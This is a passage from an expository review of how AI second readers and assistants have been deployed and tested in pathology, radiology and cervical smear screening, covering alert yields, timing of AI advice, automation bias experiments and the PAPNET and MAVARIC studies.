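These 832 alerts averaged about 52 a month for the whole laboratory. Three quarters required no change to the diagnosis. The most common causes were dead tissue, changes resembling a fibroadenoma (a benign breast tumour) and harmless overgrowth of duct cells. The other quarter, about 208 alerts, led to further sections or stains. Sandbank and colleagues estimate that reviewing the alerts added about 1% to the pathologists' working time, but they do not explain how they measured this. The estimate presumably leaves out the technicians' work on the extra sections.

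They write that the algorithm detected several misdiagnosed cancers, but none of the four amended reports they describe changed from benign to cancer. The most important was for a 30-year-old woman whose biopsy the pathologist had reported as DCIS with suspected microinvasion. After the alert, the pathologist found several areas of invasive cancer. These areas tested strongly positive for HER2, a protein that some breast cancer drugs target, so the correction mattered for her treatment. In the second case, the pathologist had already reported microinvasion and a lymph-node metastasis, and the alert showed that the invasive tumour was larger than first thought. The other two reports changed from benign to ADH.

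The four examples therefore include one clear case of overlooked invasive cancer, although there may have been others that the paper does not describe. Four amended reports in 12,031 slides is 0.33 per thousand slides, and there were 208 alerts for each amended report. The rates per slide would be about a quarter higher if the denominator excluded slides from cases already called invasive, on which the software could not raise an alert.

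### A next-day check in Seoul

The Seegene Medical Foundation in Seoul is a reference laboratory that examines biopsies for clinics and hospitals without a pathology department. Its system, SeeDP, checks stomach and bowel biopsies after sign-out. In *Improving quality control in the routine practice for histopathological interpretation*, Ko, Choi and colleagues (2022) explain that they wanted to keep the usual microscope reading and avoid making pathologists dependent on the algorithm.

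The pathologist reads the glass slides as soon as they are ready and signs out the report. The laboratory then scans the slides, and the software uses each slide's number to find the report. It sends the slide to a stomach algorithm if the specimen heading contains "stomach", or to a bowel algorithm if the heading contains a word such as "colon" or "rectum". The algorithm classifies the slide as malignant, dysplastic (showing precancerous change) or negative.

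The software also sorts the pathologist's written diagnosis into these classes by keyword. For example, "carcinoma" counts as malignant and "adenoma", a common precancerous polyp, as dysplastic. If this class differs from the algorithm's, pathologists can review the slide the next day or even a few hours later. Some disagreements result only from the keyword matching. A report of "low to focal high grade dysplasia" counts as malignant because it contains the word "high", so the software records a disagreement if the algorithm calls the slide dysplastic.

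Four pathologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, tried the system for three months in late 2021. They signed out 26,133 slides from 12,734 patients, and the algorithms checked all but 53 that would not scan properly. The algorithm's result differed from the pathologist's on 9.7% of slides, or about 2,530. On about 670 of these, the algorithm flagged possible malignancy and the pathologist did not. About half of the 670 were stomach biopsies with erosions, ulcers or similar changes. Conversely, the bowel algorithm classified 542 low-grade adenomas as negative.

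The pathologists reviewed 814 slides, about 3% of those checked. At least two thirds of the disagreements therefore apparently received no second look.

These reviews led to eight corrected diagnoses in seven patients. In two patients with rectal cancer, the pathologist had overlooked the piece of tissue containing the cancer and reported an adenoma in one and inflammation in the other. In a third patient, the pathologist had missed an adenoma in the same way. In a fourth, the pathologist revised the diagnosis of a difficult stomach lesion after examining deeper sections and getting a colleague's opinion.

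The errors in the other three patients were clerical. One report lacked its main diagnosis, and another included a diagnosis that did not belong there. In the third patient, the slides from two parts of the bowel had arrived in reverse order, so the pathologist attributed an adenoma to the wrong part. A second reader that compares the finished report with the slide can catch such mistakes. An algorithm that the pathologist consults only while reading the slide would miss the two typing errors, because they occur after the reading.

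### Targeted review and random review

Many laboratories already recheck a random sample of cases. In the 33 months before the trial, pathologists at Seegene reviewed 5,209 random slides and disagreed with the original diagnosis on 18, but none of these led to a revised report. During the trial, 814 reviews led to eight corrections. Sandbank and colleagues make the same argument for their 5% threshold, regarding the alerts as a quality-control sample chosen by the algorithm instead of at random.

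The comparison is fair, but random review could easily have found no errors by chance. At the error rate that SeeDP revealed, 5,209 random slides would contain only one or two errors that needed correction. If the algorithm's disagreements included every such error, targeted reviews were about 32 times as productive as random ones (26,080 divided by 814). If the algorithm missed some errors, the advantage was smaller.

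The table gives the yield of missed cancers for each deployment, using all slides checked as the denominator.

| Deployment | Slides checked | Alerts or reviews | Missed cancers | Missed cancers per 1,000 slides | Alerts or reviews per missed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maccabi, prostate | 11,429 | 560 cancer alerts | At least 1 | At least 0.09 | At most 560 |
| Maccabi, breast | 12,031 | 832 alerts | At least 1 | At least 0.08 | At most 832 |
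| Seegene, stomach and bowel | 26,080 | 814 slides reviewed | 2 | 0.08 | 407 |

The similar yields are a coincidence. The Seegene figure is a full count of the cancers found, while the Maccabi figures are based on single published examples and on the assumption that the prostate case in the poster was among the 11,429 slides. The real yield at Maccabi could be several times higher.

The yield per slide is also low partly because cancer is rare in the material. Pathologists at Seegene reported carcinoma on only 92 slides during the trial, so the two missed cancers were about 2% of the total. That percentage is more useful to a patient who has cancer, but it leaves out any cancers that both the pathologist and the algorithm missed, because nobody systematically reviewed the slides on which they agreed. The monthly random review continued during the trial and found no errors in 580 slides, but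 that is too few to rule out occasional misses.

The hidden-results stage of the English study by Browning and colleagues resembled a second read before sign-out. It yielded one additional cancer in about 3,000 slides, or roughly 0.3 per thousand, but a single case is not enough to show that the English hospitals gained more than Seegene did.

### Before or after sign-out

If the second reader finds an error before sign-out, the pathologist can correct the draft before the treating doctor or the patient receives the wrong diagnosis. However, the report may have to wait for the check. A check after sign-out does not delay the report, but a correction then requires an amended report, and someone may already have acted on the first one.

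Pathologists at Seegene read slides before scanning them, so a check before sign-out would have delayed the reports of all 12,734 patients to spare seven of them an amended report. Checking after sign-out avoided this delay and let the laboratory scan at a lower resolution than it would need for diagnosis on screen. In a laboratory that scans first, the algorithm can run while the slides wait for the pathologist, and only the flagged cases need to be held back. Such a laboratory has much less reason to leave the check until after sign-out.

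The value of a late check depends on how quickly the laboratory acts. Pathologists at Seegene recognised the errors after 1.2 days on average and corrected the reports after 3.4 days. They corrected the reports for both cancers within two days, but two other corrections took eight. Ko and colleagues report that every correction came before the patient received the result from the doctor. This depended on the gap between the report and the patient's next appointment. Where patients can read a report online as soon as the pathologist releases it, they may see an error before it is corrected.

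Without a prompt check, the laboratory's errors could go uncorrected for months. In the 33 months before the trial, staff discovered five errors when they prepared new copies of slides and found lesions that the originals had not shown. Correcting those reports took an average of 81 days. During the trial, when patients returned for another biopsy, pathologists also discovered that they had missed lesions in four biopsies taken 6 to 16 months earlier. The treating doctors considered it too late to revise the old reports and relied on the new biopsies instead. After such a delay, a patient may have gone untreated or begun the wrong treatment, which also raises the question of what the laboratory owes them.

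The timing at Maccabi was less clear. The breast algorithm analysed slides while the pathologist was reading them, and Sandbank and colleagues say that the alerts usually had little effect on when the report went out. But they also describe amended sign-out reports, so at least some alerts led to changes after the first report was complete.

### When most alerts lead nowhere

Each pathologist in the Seegene trial reviewed about 68 slides a month. At one missed cancer per 407 reviews, a pathologist would find one about every six months, and by then might be only glancing at each alert.

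Neither Sandbank and colleagues nor Ko and colleagues report results by month, so readers cannot tell whether pathologists became less attentive over time. A falling yield would also be hard to interpret, because pathologists who learn from the alerts may make fewer errors. A laboratory could separate the two explanations by occasionally inserting an old slide with a known missed cancer among the alerts. If pathologists dismissed more of these test alerts over time, they would be paying less attention.

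SeeDP had no alert threshold that the laboratory could raise to reduce the workload, so the laboratory had to choose which disagreements to review. It could reasonably prioritize slides that the algorithm classified as malignant and the pathologist as negative, and skip the low-grade adenomas that only the pathologist saw.

More recent work has not yet established how well second reading performs over several years. In July 2026, the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* still described the English study as one of the first real-time uses of AI in NHS histopathology. At least two of the study's three hospitals have since adopted AI assistance for routine prostate diagnosis, but the study used second reading only as a temporary stage.

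## Experiments on when the reader sees the algorithm's answer

The laboratories described so far used different software on different tissue, so we cannot tell from their errors how much depended on when the pathologist saw the algorithm's answer. An experiment can keep the images and the algorithm the same and change only what the reader sees and when they see it.

The order in which readers answer can change the final classification only if one reader sees another's answer before settling on their own, because their answers are then no longer independent. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rule to combine answers that three eye specialists and an algorithm had already given independently on 6,904 photographs of the retina. The algorithm and one specialist were the first two readers, and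 a second specialist's answer settled any disagreement. This amounts to a majority vote of three, so swapping the two specialists changed how many readings were needed but never the final classification.

The experiments with pathologists described here mainly measured how far they follow an algorithm, especially when it is wrong. The best direct evidence on whether it matters if readers see the algorithm's answer before or after making their own assessment comes from radiology.

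### How far pathologists move towards the software's estimate

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate tumour cell percentage, the share of cells in a piece of tissue that are tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before molecular tests because a sample with few tumour cells may contain too little tumour DNA and produce a false negative. Pathologists usually judge it by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

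The participants first estimated the percentage on 20 image patches of breast and bowel cancer without help. After a two-week washout, they estimated the same patches again with an algorithm's percentage on the screen and coloured dots on the cells it had detected. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran on half the patches. The researchers used real output from the algorithm, which detected cells very accurately on about half the patches and made substantial errors on the rest.

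The algorithm reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. This effect was statistically significant across the experiment, but the effect of time pressure on accuracy was not.

Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been on the correct side without the algorithm followed it to the wrong side, which is called a negative consultation. Participants followed correct advice from the wrong side to the correct one in only 29. Judged by the threshold, following the algorithm did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. For example, if the true figure is 26%, a change from 32%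 to 24% cuts the error from six points to two but moves the sample to the wrong side.

The 7% is close to the 6 to 11% that a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found in other medical specialties. However, the 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the algorithm was on the correct side and could not have caused a negative consultation, so the rate must have been higher where the algorithm was on the wrong side. On the other hand, the unaided round always came first and nobody repeated it. Someone who estimates 27% one day may well estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice, so some of the 38 changes, and some of the 29, were probably ordinary inconsistency.

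### The weight of advice

Psychologists measure how far advice moves a numerical judgement with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the algorithm suggests 10%, and the pathologist settles on 20%. The weight is (20 − 30) / (10 − 30), or 0.5, because the pathologist has moved halfway to the algorithm's answer. The weight would be 0 if the pathologist ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely. If the true figure is 30%, the pathologist has replaced a correct estimate with one below the 25% threshold.

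The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can be negative or greater than 1. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a version that always lies between 0 and 1, which averaged 0.51. This version ignores the direction of the change. A pathologist who starts at 30%, receives the advice "10%" and moves away from it to 40% scores 0.25, although the original ratio is −0.5. Part of the 0.51 may therefore be random variation between the two rounds. A regression that took direction into account gave a weight of 0.44 to the algorithm's estimate and 0.55 to the participant's own.

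A weight near one half can be reasonable, since averaging is sensible when two estimates are independent and about equally good, and people often give advice too little weight. It is more important that readers give good advice more weight than bad, which the participants did to some extent. The algorithm's weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away, so they still moved almost a third of the way towards the worse answer. The difference may be exaggerated, because an unusually poor first estimate would tend to improve on a second attempt even without advice, and that improvement looks like a response to good advice.

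### Time pressure and experience

Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent. There were 19 among the 280 assisted estimates with the countdown and 19 among the 280 without it. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because the errors varied so much within each group of 19 that a difference of eight points could easily be due to chance.

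The evidence is stronger that hurried participants relied more on the algorithm in general. Average reliance, measured on the adjusted scale, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. But a countdown on each image is artificial. In a laboratory, the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting, and a pathologist can spend longer on a difficult case and less on the next.

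More experienced participants relied less on the algorithm. Across four groups, from under 5 years' experience to over 15, reliance fell by about 0.06 from each group to the next. This implies a difference of about 0.18 between the least and most experienced, although only two participants had under 5 years' experience. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the algorithm slightly less.

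Relying less on the algorithm reduces the harm from its bad advice but also the benefit from its good advice. The analysis does not show that experienced pathologists were better at telling good advice from bad, so a laboratory cannot assume that its senior staff can safely work with the algorithm's results visible.

Confidence with the algorithm had the opposite association. Participants who felt surer of an assisted estimate had usually moved closer to the algorithm's figure. Average confidence also rose, from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. The experiment cannot show whether confidence led people to accept the advice or agreement with the algorithm reassured them.

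### When the software repeats the pathologist's mistake

An algorithm can also do harm without changing a pathologist's mind, because if it makes the same mistake, its answer looks like confirmation. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) examined this in the same 28 participants' estimates, looking at cases where both the unaided and the assisted estimate were wrong by more than five points.

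When the algorithm erred in the same direction as the participants and its answer was within 15 points of their own estimate, they gave its answer a weight of 0.60 in their final answer and their own estimate a weight of 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Average confidence was 3.87 when the algorithm's answer was close and 3.24 when it was not. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

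The difference in weights is suggestive but not conclusive. A regression has trouble separating the influence of two numbers on a third when the two are close together. The researchers also selected the two groups by different rules: for the close group only, they required the algorithm to be wrong in the same direction as the participant.

They also report that time pressure weakened the bias, contrary to their expectation. This result has a simpler explanation. Their measure was how strongly the distance between the final estimate and the advice grew with the distance between the first estimate and the advice. If a participant always gives advice the weight *w*, then:

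final distance from advice = (1 − *w*) × initial distance from advice

The coefficient fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. A participant with no confirmation bias who always moved 35% of the way towards the advice without the countdown, and 44% with it, would produce exactly these figures. The result may therefore be another measure of the same increase in reliance under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias may take over when time is short.

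False confirmation is a risk in every design, even when the pathologist reads first. A pathologist who has wrongly called a biopsy benign may become more confident in that diagnosis after the algorithm labels the biopsy "not suspicious" or, as a second reader, raises no alert. The record does not show this effect, because the first and final diagnoses are the same.

### Right and wrong advice about a diagnosis

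Pathologists often can't compromise between their own diagnosis and the algorithm's, as they can when estimating a percentage. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, asked 11 pathologists to distinguish two kinds of liver cancer, hepatocellular carcinoma and cholangiocarcinoma. The distinction affects treatment because a liver transplant is an accepted option for many patients with hepatocellular carcinoma but is often unsuitable for those with cholangiocarcinoma.

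Each pathologist read 80 slides twice, at least two weeks apart. They had an AI assistant for half the slides in the first session and for the other half in the second. This is a stronger design than always reading without help first, because practice affects both conditions equally. To use it, the pathologist looked over the slide, cut out one or more patches of tumour and uploaded them. The assistant returned a probability for each diagnosis and a heatmap.

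Overall accuracy was 89.8% without the assistant and 91.4% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference became significant when the researchers left out two pathologists who did not fit their experience categories, but this made the assistant look better because those two had done worse with it than without it.

The small average effect combined two large, opposite ones. The assistant multiplied the pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 on slides where it was right and divided them by about four on slides where it was wrong. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a pathologist who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. For that pathologist, correct advice would raise accuracy to about 97%, and wrong advice would lower it to about 69%. These percentages only illustrate the size of the effect, because pathologists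 were probably less than 90% accurate on the slides the assistant got wrong.

Kiani and colleagues found both effects at every level of experience. This qualifies the finding that experienced pathologists rely less on an algorithm, although the subgroups of two or three people were too small to reveal modest differences. Wrong advice misled the pathologists even though they had to examine the slide and choose a patch before they received any advice, much as they would in on-demand use. They did not have to record a diagnosis first, so the experiment does not show whether that would have helped.

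A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, calls the study one of the clearest demonstrations in liver pathology that AI can both help and harm. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found the same pattern when eight pathologists read 115 larynx biopsies with and without an algorithm. With the algorithm, they were more accurate on invasive cancer and high-grade precancerous change, but over-reliance led some of them to miss invasive cancers they had diagnosed correctly without it.

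Zhu and colleagues mention another small study, by Meyer, in which pathologists were willing to trust AI whether or not it was accurate. That would be worse than the result of the tumour-cell experiment, where participants gave bad advice less weight than good advice.

These experiments show that an algorithm's wrong answers can mislead pathologists. The researchers compared reading with and without an algorithm but did not vary when its answer appeared, so the results do not establish when a laboratory should show it.

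### Before or after a provisional decision

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied when readers saw the algorithm's answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven of them saw the algorithm's answers together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional decision on every finding, clicked a button to reveal the answers, and could then revise their decisions. These arrangements correspond to preprocessing with visible and hidden results, respectively.

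The algorithm gave each finding a confidence score and marked findings that scored at least 60% with a red triangle. The researchers used the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer.

| Result | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional decision |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
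| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Missed findings that were present | 16% | 17% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, clearer findings | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, clearer findings | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

"Clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, so that the majority opinion was most reliable.

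Deciding first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the algorithm, whether it was right or wrong. The clearest evidence comes from findings near the 60% threshold, where the algorithm's confidence was almost the same but only those above the threshold had a red triangle. Among radiologists who saw the answers at once, the share who reported a finding rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who decided first, it rose from 25% to 40%. The triangle therefore influenced the readers more when it was visible from the start.

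The eight radiologists who decided before seeing the algorithm's answer resisted wrong advice largely by ignoring all advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional decisions, including just 5% of those that disagreed with the algorithm. Of the 70 changes, 47 added a finding that the algorithm had flagged. The algorithm flagged 11% of all findings, so these radiologists must have judged about 1,160 flagged findings. The 47 additions raised the share of flagged findings they reported by only about four percentage points.

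The more accurate order overall depends on how often the algorithm is right. For the clearer findings, showing its answers at once raised accuracy by two percentage points when the algorithm was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong. If *p* is the algorithm's accuracy, the gain is larger than the loss when 2*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above two thirds. The algorithm was right on 94% of all findings, so the group that saw its answers at once should have done slightly better, and it did. However, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and the calculation treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad.

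The order also made less difference for critical findings, which require immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged critical findings when they saw the answers at once and 65% when they decided first. For non-critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation. They suggest that readers put more effort into critical findings.

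Deciding first did not appear to take longer. The average times were 189 and 191 seconds per image, but they varied so much between readers that the experiment could have missed a difference of half a minute. The radiologists who decided first also found the algorithm less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The last difference could matter in a laboratory, where an unresolved disagreement ought to lead to further checks.

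The interface may explain part of the reluctance to revise. To change anything, radiologists had to go back through a completed form with 33 findings. In the Galen Second Read study, however, pathologists corrected more than a third of their missed positive readings. The 5% rate therefore does not apply to all experts who decide first, and it may depend on how clearly the software points out the disagreement and how much work it takes to respond.

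Earlier experiments with laypeople also gave mixed results. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants relied less on wrong advice when the design interrupted quick decisions. Fogliato and colleagues cite one study in which deciding first improved predictions marginally and another in which it made no detectable difference. Their own experiment is valuable because it tested professionals on a familiar kind of task, but it had only 19 participants, and each worked with only one of the two arrangements.

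### An algorithm in the first reader's place

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of replacing the first radiologist with an algorithm. The second reader saw the first reader's marks from the start and made the final decision, so the setup resembles preprocessing with visible results. The experiment varied whether a radiologist or an algorithm made the marks, but not when the second reader saw them.

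Four radiologists acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each case marks from either the algorithm or one of five other radiologists. They also randomly decided whether to tell the second reader where the marks came from. All marks were identical boxes.

| | Algorithm first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
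| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| First reader's accuracy | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |

The paper's abstract presents the final figures as those of the first readers, but its results section distinguishes the two. Final accuracy was lower with the algorithm first because the algorithm raised many more false alarms. The researchers estimate that in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, 208 of every 1,000 women would be recalled for further tests with the algorithm first, compared with 168 with a radiologist first.

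The second readers nevertheless corrected many of the algorithm's errors. Accuracy rose by almost seven percentage points between the first reading and the final decision when the algorithm read first, compared with half a point when a radiologist did. Some of this difference arose because the algorithm left more errors to correct. After adjusting for whether the first reader was right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were still about twice as high with the algorithm first. Second readers were therefore more willing to overturn a wrong opinion from the algorithm than one from a colleague.

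This scepticism mostly removed false alarms, but the second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had marked correctly. In all 13 cases, the first reader was the algorithm. The algorithm went first in about half of the 368 readings of cancerous breasts, so these dismissals reduced final sensitivity by about seven percentage points, more than the difference in sensitivity between the two arrangements. Readers also rejected correct flags in the Galen Second Read study, although in this experiment the marks were visible from the start.

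The readers may have been unusually wary of this algorithm because the researchers had given them a summary of its performance and typical mistakes, and because more than a quarter of the healthy breasts had a false mark. Telling the second reader the source of the first reading increased the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. A pathologist will normally know that a mark comes from software but may know less about the software's typical mistakes, and a laboratory can easily provide that information.

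The second readers also removed some types of false mark much more often than others. They removed 63% of the marks on large benign calcifications, which are usually easy to recognise, but only 21% of those on benign masses. Equivalents in pathology might be a mark on a blood vessel in a lymph node, which a pathologist can dismiss quickly, and a mark on a small group of atypical glands, which may be convincing enough to cause a commission error.

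### From these images to a pathologist's caseload

The tumour-cell experiment used small patches that already contained the area of interest. Participants did not have to search, so it could not show whether visible marks draw attention away from unmarked tissue. Kiani and colleagues used whole slides, but every slide contained one of two cancers, and the pathologists only had to decide which. Neither experiment reproduced the situation that most concerns a prostate laboratory, where a pathologist searches many benign cores for one tiny focus. Readers do have to search X-rays and mammograms, but these show a whole body region in one or a few views, without the changes of magnification that a slide requires.

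A pathologist can also move a percentage estimate part of the way towards the algorithm's, but cannot partly accept a diagnosis of cancer. The nearest equivalent is to defer the diagnosis and order an extra stain, which was not possible in these experiments. In routine work, an extra stain would probably prevent some negative consultations from reaching the report.

The biggest difference may be how often the algorithm is wrong. The assistant for liver cancer erred on about 16% of slides, and the tumour-cell algorithm made substantial errors on about half of the patches. In the Paige Prostate reader study, the algorithm was wrong on 4.4% of slides. The algorithm led pathologists from a correct answer to a deferral or a false diagnosis of cancer in about 1.3% of readings, compared with 7% in the tumour-cell experiment.

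That improvement cannot all be credited to hidden results, because Paige Prostate differed in its accuracy, its task and the option to defer, as well as in timing. A lower error rate could also make each error more dangerous, because readers who rarely see a mistake have less reason to stay alert.

The experiments indicate that pathologists do follow wrong advice, and that recording their own decision before seeing the algorithm's answer probably makes them less likely to do so. It may also make them less likely to accept correct advice, so the total number of errors may not fall. The size of either effect on biopsies remains uncertain. The two stages of the English prostate study were closer to real practice, but they involved different cases at different times.

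A direct test would randomly assign pathologists to see the same algorithm's answers immediately, after a provisional diagnosis, or only when the answers differ from their finished diagnosis. It would also include a repeated reading without the algorithm, to measure how often pathologists change their minds anyway. Rosbach and colleagues propose future work to test designs that interrupt quick decisions, particularly under time pressure.

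Experiments on when pathologists see the algorithm's answer need enough slides on which the algorithm is wrong. If it misses 4% of cancers, a set of 500 cancerous slides would include only about 20 misses. Researchers could add more slides that the algorithm gets wrong, but pathologists who see frequent errors may become warier than they would be in practice. If the pathologists agree beforehand, a laboratory could instead mix a few known misses into their ordinary work over several months and remove these test cases before sign-out.

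## Cervical smear screening: automated rescreening and automated preselection

Laboratories that read cervical smears have been choosing between these designs since the 1990s, and researchers have compared them on tens of thousands of smears from routine screening. The first systems rechecked smears that a person had called negative. Later ones picked out small parts of each smear, so a person no longer had to search the whole smear.

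### A few abnormal cells among many thousands

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of loose cells from the surface of the cervix. Screening programmes use it to find precancerous changes while they are still easy to treat. Doctors and nurses used to spread the cells onto a glass slide, where blood and mucus could hide them. In liquid-based cytology, the sample goes into a vial of preservative, and a machine deposits the cells on the slide in a cleaner, more even layer. One slide holds 5,000 to 100,000 cells, according to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*. Only a few of them may be abnormal, and these can be anywhere on the slide.

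The first reader is usually a specially trained technician, called a screener, not a doctor. Screeners issue most negative results themselves and refer abnormal-looking slides to a pathologist. US federal rules limit a screener to 100 slides in a working day of at least eight hours. They also require the laboratory to rescreen at least 10% of the cases it has called negative. New York State's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed a similar standard, in which the rescreened cases include both a random selection and cases from women at increased risk of cervical cancer.

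Rescreening a random tenth of negative smears catches few errors. Suppose a laboratory calls 10,000 smears negative and 20 of them contain high-grade changes. Its staff would reread 1,000 smears, which would include on average only two of the 20, and they might miss those two as well. In a comment to a US advisory committee, Gill (2012) argued that rescreening is probably less sensitive than the first reading. Gill cites a laboratory that rescreened 200,000 Pap tests in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners, a result Gill suspects reflects self-delusion.

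### Rechecking the smears called negative

Two machines from the 1990s were meant to improve on rescreening a random tenth of negative smears. PAPNET, from Neuromedical Systems, scanned smears that a screener had called negative. Its neural networks, a form of machine learning also used in many of today's tissue algorithms, picked out the most suspicious cells. A person then viewed images of these cells on a monitor and decided whether to re-examine the smear under the microscope. PAPNET was an AI second reader, but it required more human work than Galen Second Read because someone had to check images for every smear, not only for flagged ones.

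NeoPath's AutoPap 300 QC selected the more suspicious negative smears for rescreening, but people did all the visual examination.

The main objection to PAPNET was its price. Relias Media's *Screening with PapNet is better, but cost/benefit ratio questioned* describes a January 1998 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that found PAPNET only slightly better than manual reading and 20 to 30 times as expensive. Timothy O'Leary, the pathologist who conducted the study, argues in *Rescreening Pap smears ineffective, study says* that far more cervical cancers result from a lack of screening than from missed smears. He says 80% of cervical cancers occur in women who have not had a smear for five years.

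A gynaecologist in the same Relias Media article replies that patients should decide for themselves, and that most of his patients were willing to pay the $49 fee, which insurers often would not cover. It may be reasonable for a woman who attends regularly to buy a second check, since she gains nothing from money spent on reaching others. O'Leary's argument is much stronger for a health service with a fixed budget. Checking the 10,000 negative smears in the example at $49 each would cost $490,000, or $24,500 for each of the 20 errors even if PAPNET exposed them all.

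### From rechecking to preselection

Rechecking always adds work, because someone has already read the smear. The same technology saves work if it takes over part of the first reading, and Neuromedical Systems soon sought approval to use PAPNET this way.

The PRISMATIC trial, sponsored by the NHS research programme, tested PAPNET on 21,700 routine smears (Bosanquet and colleagues, 1999, *Assessment of automated primary screening on PAPNET of cervical smears*). Screeners used PAPNET to classify each smear as negative or needing microscope review, and the laboratories also screened the same smears conventionally. Sensitivity for abnormal smears was 82% with PAPNET and 83% without it. Average screening and reporting time fell from 10.4 to 3.9 minutes per smear with PAPNET.

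Specificity was 77% with PAPNET and 42% without it, but the 42% cannot apply to all women screened, because it would mean that conventional screening raised a false alarm in most healthy women. The independent reviewers who determined the correct answers examined 2,906 abnormal smears and only 298 negative ones, so the 42% presumably describes a set made up mostly of smears that at least one method had found suspicious. The sensitivities are also uncertain, because the reviewers saw few of the smears in which both methods might have missed an abnormality.

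Bosanquet and colleagues recommended carefully controlled projects to introduce PAPNET. *Computer system boosts accuracy of cervical testing* (Kmietowicz, *BMJ*, 1999) reported that British laboratories could have it by the end of the year. Instead, PAPNET disappeared from the market, as did the AutoPap 300 QC. NeoPath merged with a competitor, and the new company replaced the AutoPap 300 QC with a machine that did the first reading and later became the BD FocalPoint.

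FocalPoint scans each slide and ranks it by how likely it is to contain abnormal cells. It can mark the least suspicious slides, up to a quarter of the total, for "no further review", and the laboratory may report these as negative without anyone looking at them. For the other slides, a motorised microscope shows the screener ten fields of view. If any of the ten contains abnormal cells, the screener reads the whole slide.

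The ThinPrep Imaging System, from Hologic, takes the screener to 22 fields on every slide. If anything in them looks abnormal, the screener must read the whole slide. The system does not rank slides or exempt any from reading. Both systems resemble preprocessing with visible results, but they go further than the Utrecht trials did, because a screener who finds nothing abnormal in the selected fields can report the smear as negative without looking at the rest. In Utrecht, the pathologist was still responsible for the unmarked tissue.

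American workload rules reflect the saving. As CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains, a slide counts as half a slide if the screener reads only the selected fields and as one and a half if a full reading follows. If *f* is the share of slides that need a full reading, then:

average workload per slide = 0.5 + *f*

If 10% of slides need a full reading, a screener could report up to 167 slides a day (100 / 0.6) instead of 100. The advantage disappears if half need one. Preselection therefore suits screening, where most slides are normal, much better than work where abnormal findings are common.

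### The MAVARIC trial

Most early studies found that screeners detected more abnormalities with automation, but many of these studies changed the slide preparation as well as the reading method. Davey and colleagues split samples from 55,164 women and found that automated reading of liquid-based slides detected 1.29 more confirmed high-grade lesions per 1,000 women than manual reading of conventional smears, but the better slides may explain the difference. Roberts and colleagues separated the two effects by including manual reading of liquid-based slides. Its sensitivity for high-grade disease was 86.8%, against 81.1% with the ThinPrep Imaging System.

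The most reliable test is a randomised trial from Greater Manchester, which Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues published in 2011 as *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)*. The trial included 72,837 liquid-based samples taken between 2006 and 2009 from women in the ordinary screening programme. The researchers randomly assigned 24,566 to manual reading alone and 48,271 to both manual and automation-assisted reading. The assisted readings used either FocalPoint or the ThinPrep Imaging System.

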